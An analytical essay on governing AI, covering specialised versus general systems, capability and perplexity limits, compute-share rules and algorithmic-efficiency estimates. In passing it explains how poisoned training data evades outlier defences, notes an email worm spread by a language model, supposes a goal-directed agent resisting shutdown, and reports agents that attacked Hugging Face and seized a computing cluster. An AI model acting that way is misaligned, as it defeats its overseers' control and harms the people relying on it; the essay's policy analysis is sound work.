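Many people distrust specialisation because of what it has done to workers. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue that this objection supports the case for specialised machines. Critics of the assembly line, such as the French sociologist Georges Friedmann, described labour divided into crumbs, which left workers bored, damaged and without a sense of purpose. A machine that does one thing all day suffers none of this, yet it can still gain the productivity that Adam Smith saw in a pin factory that split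 the work into eighteen operations. The argument assumes that algorithms have no interests that anyone has a duty to protect. Readers who think that future AI systems might have welfare will find it less convincing.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues judge a system's generality by how many tasks outsiders can ask it to do, whatever its inner workings. By this measure, mixture-of-experts models such as Trinity Large are general even though their parts specialise, because customers can use one system for all kinds of tasks. Drexler cited an early model of this type, whose parts had specialised spontaneously during training, as evidence that intelligence involves a division of labour.

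Stein's paradox, a result in statistics, is a more technical objection to specialisation. Suppose someone measures ten unrelated quantities once each, with an error variance of 1 for each measurement. Taking the measurements at face value gives a total expected squared error of 10. Shrinking all ten towards zero, by a factor calculated from the ten together, lowers the expected total whatever the true values are, and lowers it to 2 if they are all zero. Learning from unrelated data together can therefore give a lower total error than learning from each set separately, which is a theoretical reason to train one model on everything.

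El-Mhamdi and colleagues answer that this ignores how much computation is needed and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. They could have added that the guarantee covers only the total error. The error on any one of the ten quantities may grow, which matters to someone who needs one answer to be right, such as the dose of a drug.

Unsafe data is their main technical concern. An attacker can poison a model by planting bad examples in its training data, and the leading defences look for examples unusually far from the rest. In a model with many parameters, honest examples are already widely scattered. Their typical distance from the average grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, so with a hundred times as many dimensions, a bad example can lie about ten times as far from the average without standing out. Privacy is also harder to protect in a large model,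 because the standard method adds noise to every parameter. A model that accepts longer inputs also gives users more ways to get around its safeguards through prompts.

These arguments all favor smaller models rather than narrower ones, since a huge model that only transcribed speech would have the same weaknesses in its parameters. The argument against generality itself is that developers of general models collect text from all over the web, including dubious sources, and a poisoned or private document is harder to spot in such a mixed collection than in a uniform one.

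El-Mhamdi and colleagues also discuss power, comparing the builders of all-purpose AI with the firms that ran company towns in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and served as employer, landlord, shopkeeper and schoolmaster. Those firms promised their workers more than they delivered, and the company towns did not last. The 2023 breach of Microsoft's online email service is a modern example of the risk of relying on one provider. Foreign intruders compromised several American institutions and may have endangered every other customer of the same cloud. A firm or a country may have good reasons to own a system that does everything, since it gains independence, but the people who have to rely on that system bear the risk.

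They complain that the law sometimes favours general systems over narrow ones. By their account, lobbying left the EU's AI Act stricter on some specialised models than on models sold as general.

### Parts that people can test and replace

Engineers in older industries reached similar conclusions from studying accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems. The systems most at risk are complex, meaning their parts interact in ways operators cannot easily see, and tightly coupled, meaning a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant is both, while a pipeline is much simpler because an operator can see what flows where.

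The lesson for AI would be to use small parts with few connections, and to leave pauses between them so that someone can check the results. Splitting a large system into parts achieves little if the parts remain fully connected. Twenty modules that can all exchange data with one another form 190 pairs that might interact badly, compared with only 19 if the modules work in a chain.

Software engineers already work like this. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point to SHA-256, a small function that computes a digital fingerprint of a file. Because it does nothing else, specialists have been able to study it very thoroughly, and nearly all modern software systems now rely on it. Another established rule is to give each part only the access it needs. An image classifier needs the images and a processor, but not the internet, the file system or the webcam. If it is faulty or someone has tampered with it,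 the damage is roughly limited to what it can access. This holds only if the next part treats its output as untrusted. Security researchers have shown, for example, that a language model that answers email automatically can spread a worm from one inbox to another.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) make the argument from testing more bluntly in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an article mainly about the ideologies behind the pursuit of AGI. They argue that engineers know how to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can adequately test the safety of a system with no defined purpose. They urge researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks. They also severely criticize the movement that warns of superintelligence, so one can accept the argument from testing without sharing MIRI's fears.

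Supporters differ on how precisely a task can be defined. Programmers can specify some conventional software so precisely that they can prove mathematically, before running it, that it meets the specification. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are not well suited to this, and they list translation among tasks that are extremely hard to specify. Drexler uses translation to show that a system can stick to its task without a formal specification.

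The two views are compatible if one separates the limits of a task from how well it is done. An engineer can state exactly what goes into a translator and what it can access, but testers have to sample its work and argue about its quality because nobody can define a good translation exactly.

When people disagree about the goal itself, El-Mhamdi and colleagues would specify who decides. They describe WeBuildAI, software that allocates food donations. Donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity that runs the scheme all have a vote, and each can either write down a model of their own preferences or let the software learn one. They also warn against too much specialisation, because a tool fitted very closely to one setting may fail in any other.

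### A drug-discovery programme, built two ways

Medical research is a useful test because it is so broad. Nate Soares of MIRI once imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer, with no instructions against stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that curing cancer need not be anyone's single task. Research already consists of many jobs, from modelling cells to allocating money, and the law requires human oversight of the most sensitive ones.

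Suppose a company is looking for a drug to treat one disease. Its scientists choose a protein to target, and three separate models help with the rest of the work. Each model runs on a machine without internet access, takes in a file in a fixed format and returns another. A scientist approves each file before it goes to the next stage.

| Model | What the scientists can specify | How they can test it | If they switch it off |
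|---|---|---|---|
| **Structure:** predicts the protein's shape and which molecules will fit it | The inputs, the outputs and the accuracy required | Compare its predictions with laboratory measurements that it did not see in training | The laboratory measures shapes itself, more slowly |
| **Toxicity:** predicts which molecules will harm patients | A list of harms, such as liver damage, and an acceptable error rate for each | Try it on known safe and harmful drugs that it did not see in training | Every molecule goes to laboratory tests |
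| **Trial design:** drafts the plan for testing the drug on people | What a plan must contain, such as doses, patient numbers and rules for stopping early | Recalculate its numbers and compare its plans with past trials | Staff write the plan |

Suppose the structure model proposes 1,000 molecules, of which 100 are toxic. The toxicity model catches 90 percent of the toxic ones and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the others. It passes 820 molecules, and 10 of those are toxic. The toxic share has fallen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 82, which helps a great deal but is still far too high for patients. The scientists can estimate this from the tests before they rely on the model, so they know they still need to run experiments on cells and animals.

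A statistician can check some of the trial plan by hand. Suppose the trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 30 to 20 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The standard formula gives 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1², or about 290 patients in each group. If the model's draft has 100, the statistician will notice. An ethics committee would decide whether the trial is fair to the patients, as it does now, because a formula can't settle that.

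Now suppose the company hands the whole programme to one agent, with a budget, internet access and an account at a contract laboratory. The scientists can specify the goal and some prohibitions, but the agent chooses the steps, which is the point of using it. They can test it on past programmes, but success there is weaker evidence of how it will handle situations that never came up, and when it fails they have to work out which of its many abilities caused the failure. They can switch it off, but then all the work stops at once, and any orders it has placed with the laboratory still stand. An agent with a goal that takes years to reach may also resist being switched off, a problem that does not arise with a model that scores one file and stops.

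The agent has advantages too. It might redesign the molecule at the start because the trial will need a pill rather than an injection, whereas with separate models a person has to make that connection. Separate models can also pass their own tests but fail when combined, for instance if the structure model favours a type of molecule that was missing from the toxicity model's training data. The company could make the agent safer by cutting off its internet access, requiring approval for every order and keeping a record of each step, but each restriction would make the agent more like the three separate models.

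The separate models have their clearest advantage in testing. They do less to limit dangerous abilities, because a model that can recognise poisons in order to reject them can also find them for somebody who wants one. Using separate models hardly changes who holds power if the same company owns all three, although no single model could run the programme by itself. Power would shift more if independent suppliers made competing versions of each model, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend. Their example is the AT Protocol, a set of technical rules for social media under which different organisations can store the posts, label them and choose what each reader sees.

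## The case for governing general systems by other means

A compute cap and a preference for narrow systems both mean giving up some general systems. Many people who worry about AI don't want to give these up, and think other rules could deal with the danger with less sacrifice. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI would limit what models can do. Several researchers would limit the share of computing power that companies use to make their models more capable. More sceptical writers see no need for a special limit and would regulate AI much like earlier technologies.

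### Limits on what a model can do

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back, by choice or because the law makes them, when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

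If he is right, a compute cap limits the wrong thing. Suppose two companies train models with the same amount of compute. One tests its model for dangerous abilities, guards it against theft and monitors its use, while the other does none of this. A cap would treat both models the same, whereas a rule about capabilities and safeguards could permit only the first. Such a rule would also not need revising as better methods reduced the compute needed to produce a dangerous ability.

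Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He does want to go more slowly, however. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The November essay proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to the leading companies, which Diario TI summarises:

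1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) when they start to train it or use it internally, and not only when they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers check models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.
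4. After training a much more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later ones, except for safety work. An agency can lengthen the wait.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without a matching improvement in safety.

The fifth principle is Amodei's alternative to a compute cap. Diario TI reports that he prefers it to limits on computing power and suggests CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the agency. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports the same and adds that the agency could block a model even if it posed no imminent risk. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. Part of his reasoning appears in an earlier Anthropic framework, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in which Anthropic wanted to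 move eventually from compute thresholds to capability thresholds because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

Compute would still help determine which developers the rules cover. The framework applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Hot Air objects to the same 10^25 FLOP threshold in sample legislation from Anthropic, arguing that it is only a hundredth of what leading models now use and would cover much smaller companies. The revenue and spending conditions would exempt most of those companies if lawmakers kept these conditions.

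Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles voluntarily. According to The Business Times, it has delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to research better ones. This 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

On the same day, 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Altman and Brockman write that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose two principles for the industry, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026): "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence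 becomes compared with humans, and a requirement that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

The first of these goes further than anything in Amodei's list. Amodei would allow a model once its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman think humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Altman expects the limits to rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable.

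Altman and Brockman's proposal is weaker on enforcement. Diario TI points out that it relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role, while Amodei wants binding law because a single company that breaks its promises could endanger the public. According to Infobae, Altman and Brockman also acknowledge that interpreting the criteria will take some judgement.

### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

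A limit on how smart a model may be requires some way to measure how smart it is. OpenAI's main candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The better the model, the more probability it gives to the one that actually does. Testers average the result over text that the model did not see in training:

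- log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)
- perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is the average error that scaling laws predict.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's own scores on data from its internal code. The table combines the figures in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, and converts them to perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

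| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | More transformative abilities expected, of an unknown kind |

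A small drop in perplexity can accompany a large gain in capability. Perplexity fell by only a fifth between a model that could hold a conversation and one that could solve problems that mathematicians could not.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI much better. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he gave no value for the first limit and no date.

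Perplexity reflects better training methods as well as bigger training runs, which gives it a clear advantage over compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. A developer can also watch the score fall during training and stop the run before the score reaches a limit.

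Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses, which The Vanguard USA lists. Developers use different training data and test sets. Perplexity doesn't translate directly into performance on tasks, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Most importantly for a safety limit, chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could stop pre-training just short of the limit, then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at reasoning without the gain showing in its score.

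Even the way a model splits text into tokens can make scores misleading. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total error of 200. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities, or errors per token, are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but companies would still need to agree on a test set and keep it out of everyone's training data. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief doubts the laboratories' scores are directly comparable.

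### What supporters of a hard cap say about capability limits

Blocking a dangerous training run before it starts requires predicting what the model will be able to do. MIRI's team favours a compute cap because it thinks nobody can predict this reliably, and Pachocki's account supports that view. He says it was not obvious in advance that the abilities in the table would appear where they did. OpenAI expects more abilities to appear soon but doesn't know what they will be, and may not be testing for them. A regulator with less information than OpenAI would probably be no better at predicting them.

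Amodei could answer that a regulator doesn't need to predict everything. It could let training continue in small steps, test the model after each one, and stop when the results approach a threshold. That would work if dangerous abilities grew gradually and tests reliably found them. Supporters of a hard cap doubt both, and once a model has crossed the threshold, someone could steal it.

Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes companies can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz supports audited risk reports but fears that a company could satisfy the rules only on paper. By his account, Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with California law while keeping a separate policy that it treats as the real one. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined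 it.

If Amodei would welcome a pause that everyone joined, he and the supporters of a cap mainly disagree about whether governments could enforce one. If he would oppose even that pause, his case depends on the benefits of going ahead and on his confidence that companies can do so safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts from the opposite judgement about safety, so better safeguards at Anthropic would not by themselves settle the disagreement.

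Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei by repeating his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). His bill also defines the danger by capability, so his method is closer to Amodei's than to MIRI's. Unlike Casar, Amodei would let a company cross the capability line once its safeguards were good enough.

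Governments can also use their control over the supply of chips to enforce a compute cap. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes that control as a significant source of leverage. Nobody has similar control over perplexity, so if a company ignored a capability limit, a government might well have to enforce it by cutting off the company's chips.

### Limits on what companies do with their compute

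When a government stops a company from training bigger models, the company still has its chips. It could leave them idle, but it could also use them to serve customers or to study safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group of AI forecasters published in the summer of 2026, would require companies to do these useful things instead. It offers four options:

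| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute in use serves outside customers | Companies can prepare training data to use later |
| Minimum shares | 70 percent for outside customers, 25 percent for published safety research | Checking that the compute really goes where the company claims |
| Older models for AI research | Only models at least 9 months old may help | Deciding which activities count as AI research |
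| Maximum risk | Under 1 percent existential risk a month | Assessors have to estimate the risk |

Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The group would choose either the minimum shares or the age rule, starting with the simplest option and moving to better ones as regulators gained experience.

The minimum shares leave a company 5 percent of its compute for making models more capable. The company keeps earning money from customers, which makes the rule easier to accept than a shutdown, but it might also use those customers to get around the rule. An outside firm could generate training data and sell it back to the company, or the company could train on records of what its customers did. The proposal would forbid both, and auditors with extensive access to the company would check for violations.

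Safety research is harder to police because it often makes models more capable too. The group would therefore require companies to publish it. A company that secretly did capability research in its safety allocation would pay the full cost and then have to share the results with its competitors. But a company that has to publish everything might avoid testing its real products, which would make the research less useful. The group suggests starting the allocation at about 5 percent, with some exceptions to the publication rule, and raising it to 25 percent once the arrangement produces more safety than capability.

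The group itself also points out that a fixed share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, and much less when they are most dangerous. Suppose AI research passes through three stages that would take 12, 4 and 1 months at full speed, each shorter than the last because better AI speeds up the work. If the rule makes every stage take three times as long, it adds 24 months to the first stage, 8 to the second and only 2 to the last.

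The age rule does better in this respect. It allows faster progress early on and has a larger effect if AI starts to improve AI very quickly, since companies can't use each new model to build the next. Amodei's waiting period works the same way, but it lasts 60 to 90 days rather than 9 months.

AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the best option if governments can make it work. Companies could move quickly only when they had good evidence of safety, and they would have a reason to choose safer designs even at a higher cost. But in the group's example, if three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for a year and a half, the combined risk of disaster would be about 42 percent. The group gives roughly 40 percent as a possible target, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and admits that this is enormously high by the standards of aviation.

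A risk limit is also easier to abuse. A government could pressure assessors to find that a company it disliked was dangerous, and their bias would be hard to prove. A rule about shares of compute applies equally to every company, and an auditor can check compliance against records.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, supports preparing for a similar policy but would make it conditional. Governments would first work out which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. They would encourage a company to move people and compute towards applications, safety or stronger defences only if it crossed a threshold. IFP contrasts this with proposals to ban AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also prevent people from using the same chips for anything else.

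### Counting the compute

Larsen and Dean, who propose the 15 percent cap on capability research, explain how a regulator could find out how a company uses its chips. The company logs every job, recording the person responsible, the type of chip, the time used and the model or data involved. It converts the totals into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. Staff and AI classifiers then separate the work that makes models more capable from everything else. Work that improves both capability and safety counts as capability work, so a company can't exempt a project by calling it safety research.

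The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor checks them. In the paper's example of a company with no limits, the capability share is 66 percent, made up of 64 percent spent directly on research and 2 percent that serves customers but also produces material used for training. Filters against misuse and other research take 4 percent each, and 7 percent is idle. With pacing, the capability share falls to 20 percent and the customers' share rises from 19 to 51 percent.

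Each report would also describe about 30 projects from the research that supposedly doesn't improve capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 5 percent of that compute actually went to capability research, the sample would include at least one capability project about 79 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^30). The auditor would still have to recognise such a project from its description.

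Larsen and Dean acknowledge that this basic system would fail if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. They are particularly worried about computing done outside the company and mislabeled capability work, because both can happen without an outright lie. They argue that further auditing could reduce the error to as little as about 6 percent, even under such pressure.

Whether 6 percent is good enough depends on the limit. If the figure means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reports using 20 percent on capabilities could be using 26 percent. That is still far below 66 percent, so the slowdown would be real. But a company allowed only the 5 percent that AI Futures Project would leave could use more than twice its limit without the auditor noticing.

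A supporter of a hard cap would object, more basically, that a limit on shares slows companies down without forbidding any particular model. A training run that needs 60 percent of a company's chips for two months would take six months with 20 percent. If the company bought enough chips to multiply its total compute by 3.3, a 20 percent share would give it as much compute for capability research as 66 percent did before. Larsen and Dean might accept this criticism, because they see their cap mainly as a way to gain about a year for stronger measures.

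Their approach does count the small experiments on the way to a final model as capability research, whereas Aguirre's rules leave them out. This matters a great deal if future progress comes more from better methods than from larger training runs.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the need for any of these limits. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change the world, but over decades and with people remaining in control.

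Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the difference between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill and regulators demand evidence. Slow adoption would give society time to notice and correct problems.

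They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system can do only what people and institutions let it do, and that nobody has to give it unsupervised control of anything important. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI, using familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and restricted access.

They doubt that developers can prevent misuse by working on the model alone, because harm often depends on context the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email may look the same whether the sender is marketing a product or stealing passwords. Email filters and better security at banks can stop the theft whether a person or a model wrote the message.

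Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for restricting who can build or obtain powerful AI. A hard compute cap is a restriction of this kind. They argue that such restrictions are difficult to enforce and leave AI in the hands of a few companies, so that many people depend on the same few systems and are exposed to the same flaws. Better defences and accident reporting, by contrast, would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives.

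A supporter of a hard cap would reply that slow adoption protects people only from products. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased models that no customer had adopted, and according to IFP they also took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that this was a failure of ordinary security, and that better security is the remedy. The incident caused nothing close to a catastrophe. They and MIRI disagree about whether the same remedy would work against much more capable systems.

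IFP warns that in some fields, possibly including biology, new attacks may become possible faster than anyone can develop and distribute defences. A cap would give defenders more time, so someone who favours resilience might still want a temporary one.

An essay in Persuasion argues against an international treaty to ban superintelligence. It accepts the need for regulation, including independent experts who test and approve the more powerful systems, but objects to treating AI as an existential threat. AI could help someone design a deadly virus, for example, but it could also help develop a vaccine against it, and a ban on advanced systems would prevent both. The same systems might help with asteroids, climate change or food supply failures.

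The author then disputes several assumptions behind the ban. One is that anyone can measure intelligence and compare machines with people. The essay treats intelligence as a collection of abilities and a matter of judgement, and notes that a high score on a bar exam doesn't make a machine a competent lawyer. This argument counts more against OpenAI's proposal than against a hard cap, because Altman and Brockman need some way to tell how smart an AI is relative to people, whereas an inspector can count FLOPs without defining intelligence.

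Another concern is that AI could improve itself without limit. The author replies that programs have long written other programs, since compilers translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, and that almost every real process eventually levels off. The comparison with compilers is only partly convincing, because a compiler carries out a design that a person has chosen, while Pachocki says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

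The evidence is mixed on whether this is speeding up progress. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests showed capabilities growing faster in its recent models, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. According to Diario TI, METR later found that Anthropic's rate of progress had almost doubled in a year, mostly because it used its own AI, although Anthropic withheld much of the evidence.

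The Persuasion essay is also optimistic about supervision, pointing out that users can now read a chatbot's reasoning. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, which is why it wants monitoring to be the main condition for passing the first threshold. The essay is probably right that improvement will level off at some point. But MIRI's case for a cap only requires improvement to continue until AI is powerful enough to escape human control, and the essay gives no reason to expect it to stop before then.

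## How far training compute determines what a model can do

A limit on training compute holds AI back only if developers who stay below it have no other way to build very capable models. Nearly everyone agrees that more compute makes better models. They disagree about how much improved methods and data contribute, and whether these would keep improving if nobody could train larger models.

### What scaling laws show and what they leave out

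Researchers find scaling laws by training a series of models of increasing size with the same method and comparing their errors. The average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve:

- error = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Researchers choose A and α to fit their results. Hoffmann and colleagues found an α of 0.154, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093, with different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. Error falls smoothly as compute grows in both cases, but the rate depends on the training setup. Halving the error above E takes about 90 times as much compute with the first value and about 1,700 times with the second.

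A model's abilities are harder to predict from training compute than its errors. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker points out that skill at writing code has risen predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities improve erratically. Many published scaling laws also rest on fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires paying for a training run.

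Some researchers think the sudden jumps in ability come from how tests are scored. If a test gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, a model that gets steadily closer will seem to learn all at once. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counters that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a sum is right or whether a self-driving car crashes.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring ability itself. It placed 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. It estimates each test's difficulty as well as each model's ability, so it can compare models that never took the same test. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

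They then looked at three families of Llama models. Meta had trained each family with one recipe, at several sizes. Within a family, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points on average, more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. So compute has a large effect on ability when the recipe stays the same.

### Good enough for a filter

Hooker's main objection is that the way models are built keeps changing. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 easily beat Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters, and Aya 23 beat BLOOM with 4.5 percent of its parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best small models' average score rose from 39 to 77 percent in about two years. These comparisons are based on size rather than compute, so they probably exaggerate the reduction in compute. Hooker credits cleaner data and techniques that add little to the training compute, such as teaching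 a model to follow instructions or letting it look things up. She also expects new designs to replace today's, and a threshold chosen for the old designs might then mean very little.

Her most telling example is the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP that President Biden's executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded it by a factor of six but did not seem much riskier than its predecessors. Developers could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

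Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with relative ones. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models, ranked by an index of several measures related to the risks they care about. This is a sensible way to choose which models to inspect, but it would make little sense as a ban, because there is always a top 10 percent, even if every model is harmless.

Heim and Koessler (2024) concede in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Much like supporters of a cap, they defend the measure because a regulator can calculate it before training begins, while most better measures are available only later.

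They would therefore use compute only as a first filter. A large training run would bring a model to the regulator's attention, and the developer's obligations would then depend on tests of the model. European law already treats online platforms this way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its risks, even though having that many users doesn't prove that it does harm.

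This is a good answer to Hooker as far as thresholds are concerned, but a cap bans every model trained with more compute than it allows, including harmless ones. Heim and Koessler write that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take. They add that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. By that rule, a ban should start above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, as in Aguirre's proposal, and not at 10^24, as in MIRI's. MIRI sets its cap lower because it thinks that missing one dangerous model could be fatal, but even if MIRI is right, that doesn't make compute a better proxy for risk.

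### How fast a cap erodes

Suppose better methods and data make training g times as efficient each year. The best model that a cap allows then improves as if the cap itself were rising:

- effective compute after t years = cap × g^t
- years to reach a target = ln(target / cap) / ln(g)

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a model would need training methods 500 times as efficient as today's to match one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP by today's methods. If efficiency triples every year, that would take ln(500) / ln(3) = 6.21 / 1.10, or 5.7 years. On Ho and colleagues' scale, 500 times the compute is worth about 1.04 points, almost exactly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

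| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Years to match 10^25 FLOP | Years to match 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Cap needed after 2 years to keep capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP |

Only the ratio matters, so in the same number of years Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would become worth 5 × 10^29.

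The last column shows how far the cap would have to fall to offset efficiency gains. If efficiency grew 16-fold a year, the cap would have to fall within two years to an amount of compute that 16 H100s can supply in about a week. The MIRI draft lets anyone own that many chips without supervision. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem by letting more people afford a run of any given size. Sastry and colleagues, who support governing AI through compute, accept that hardware and software progress will gradually weaken many of the controls they describe.

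### Where the rates come from

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gave the first careful estimate, for image recognition. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. But the result depends on which system is chosen as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the estimated pace could vary by around a factor of ten between an easy target and a hard one.

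The lowest rate in the table, 3, comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, or 22,000-fold in total. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, a guess of about 4 by Amodei and an estimate of 3 based on the falling price of using open models.

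A serious weakness of the 2024 estimate is that it assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the statistics can't easily separate the effects of compute from those of methods. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

The rate of 6 is Ho and colleagues' central estimate from the Rosetta Stone data. They used the Llama families to work out how much of each model's score its compute explains, then measured how fast the rest of the score was rising among the leading models. That remainder rose by about 0.3 points a year, while their total scores rose by 0.55. On these figures, better methods and data account for more than half of recent progress.

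The estimates are very uncertain. The yearly gain is a factor of 5 for the first Llama family, 4 for the second and 20 for Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues don't know why the last is so much higher. Across all three, the plausible values run from 1, meaning no gain, to 50. The rate of 16 in the table is therefore quite possible on their evidence, and 60 is just above that range.

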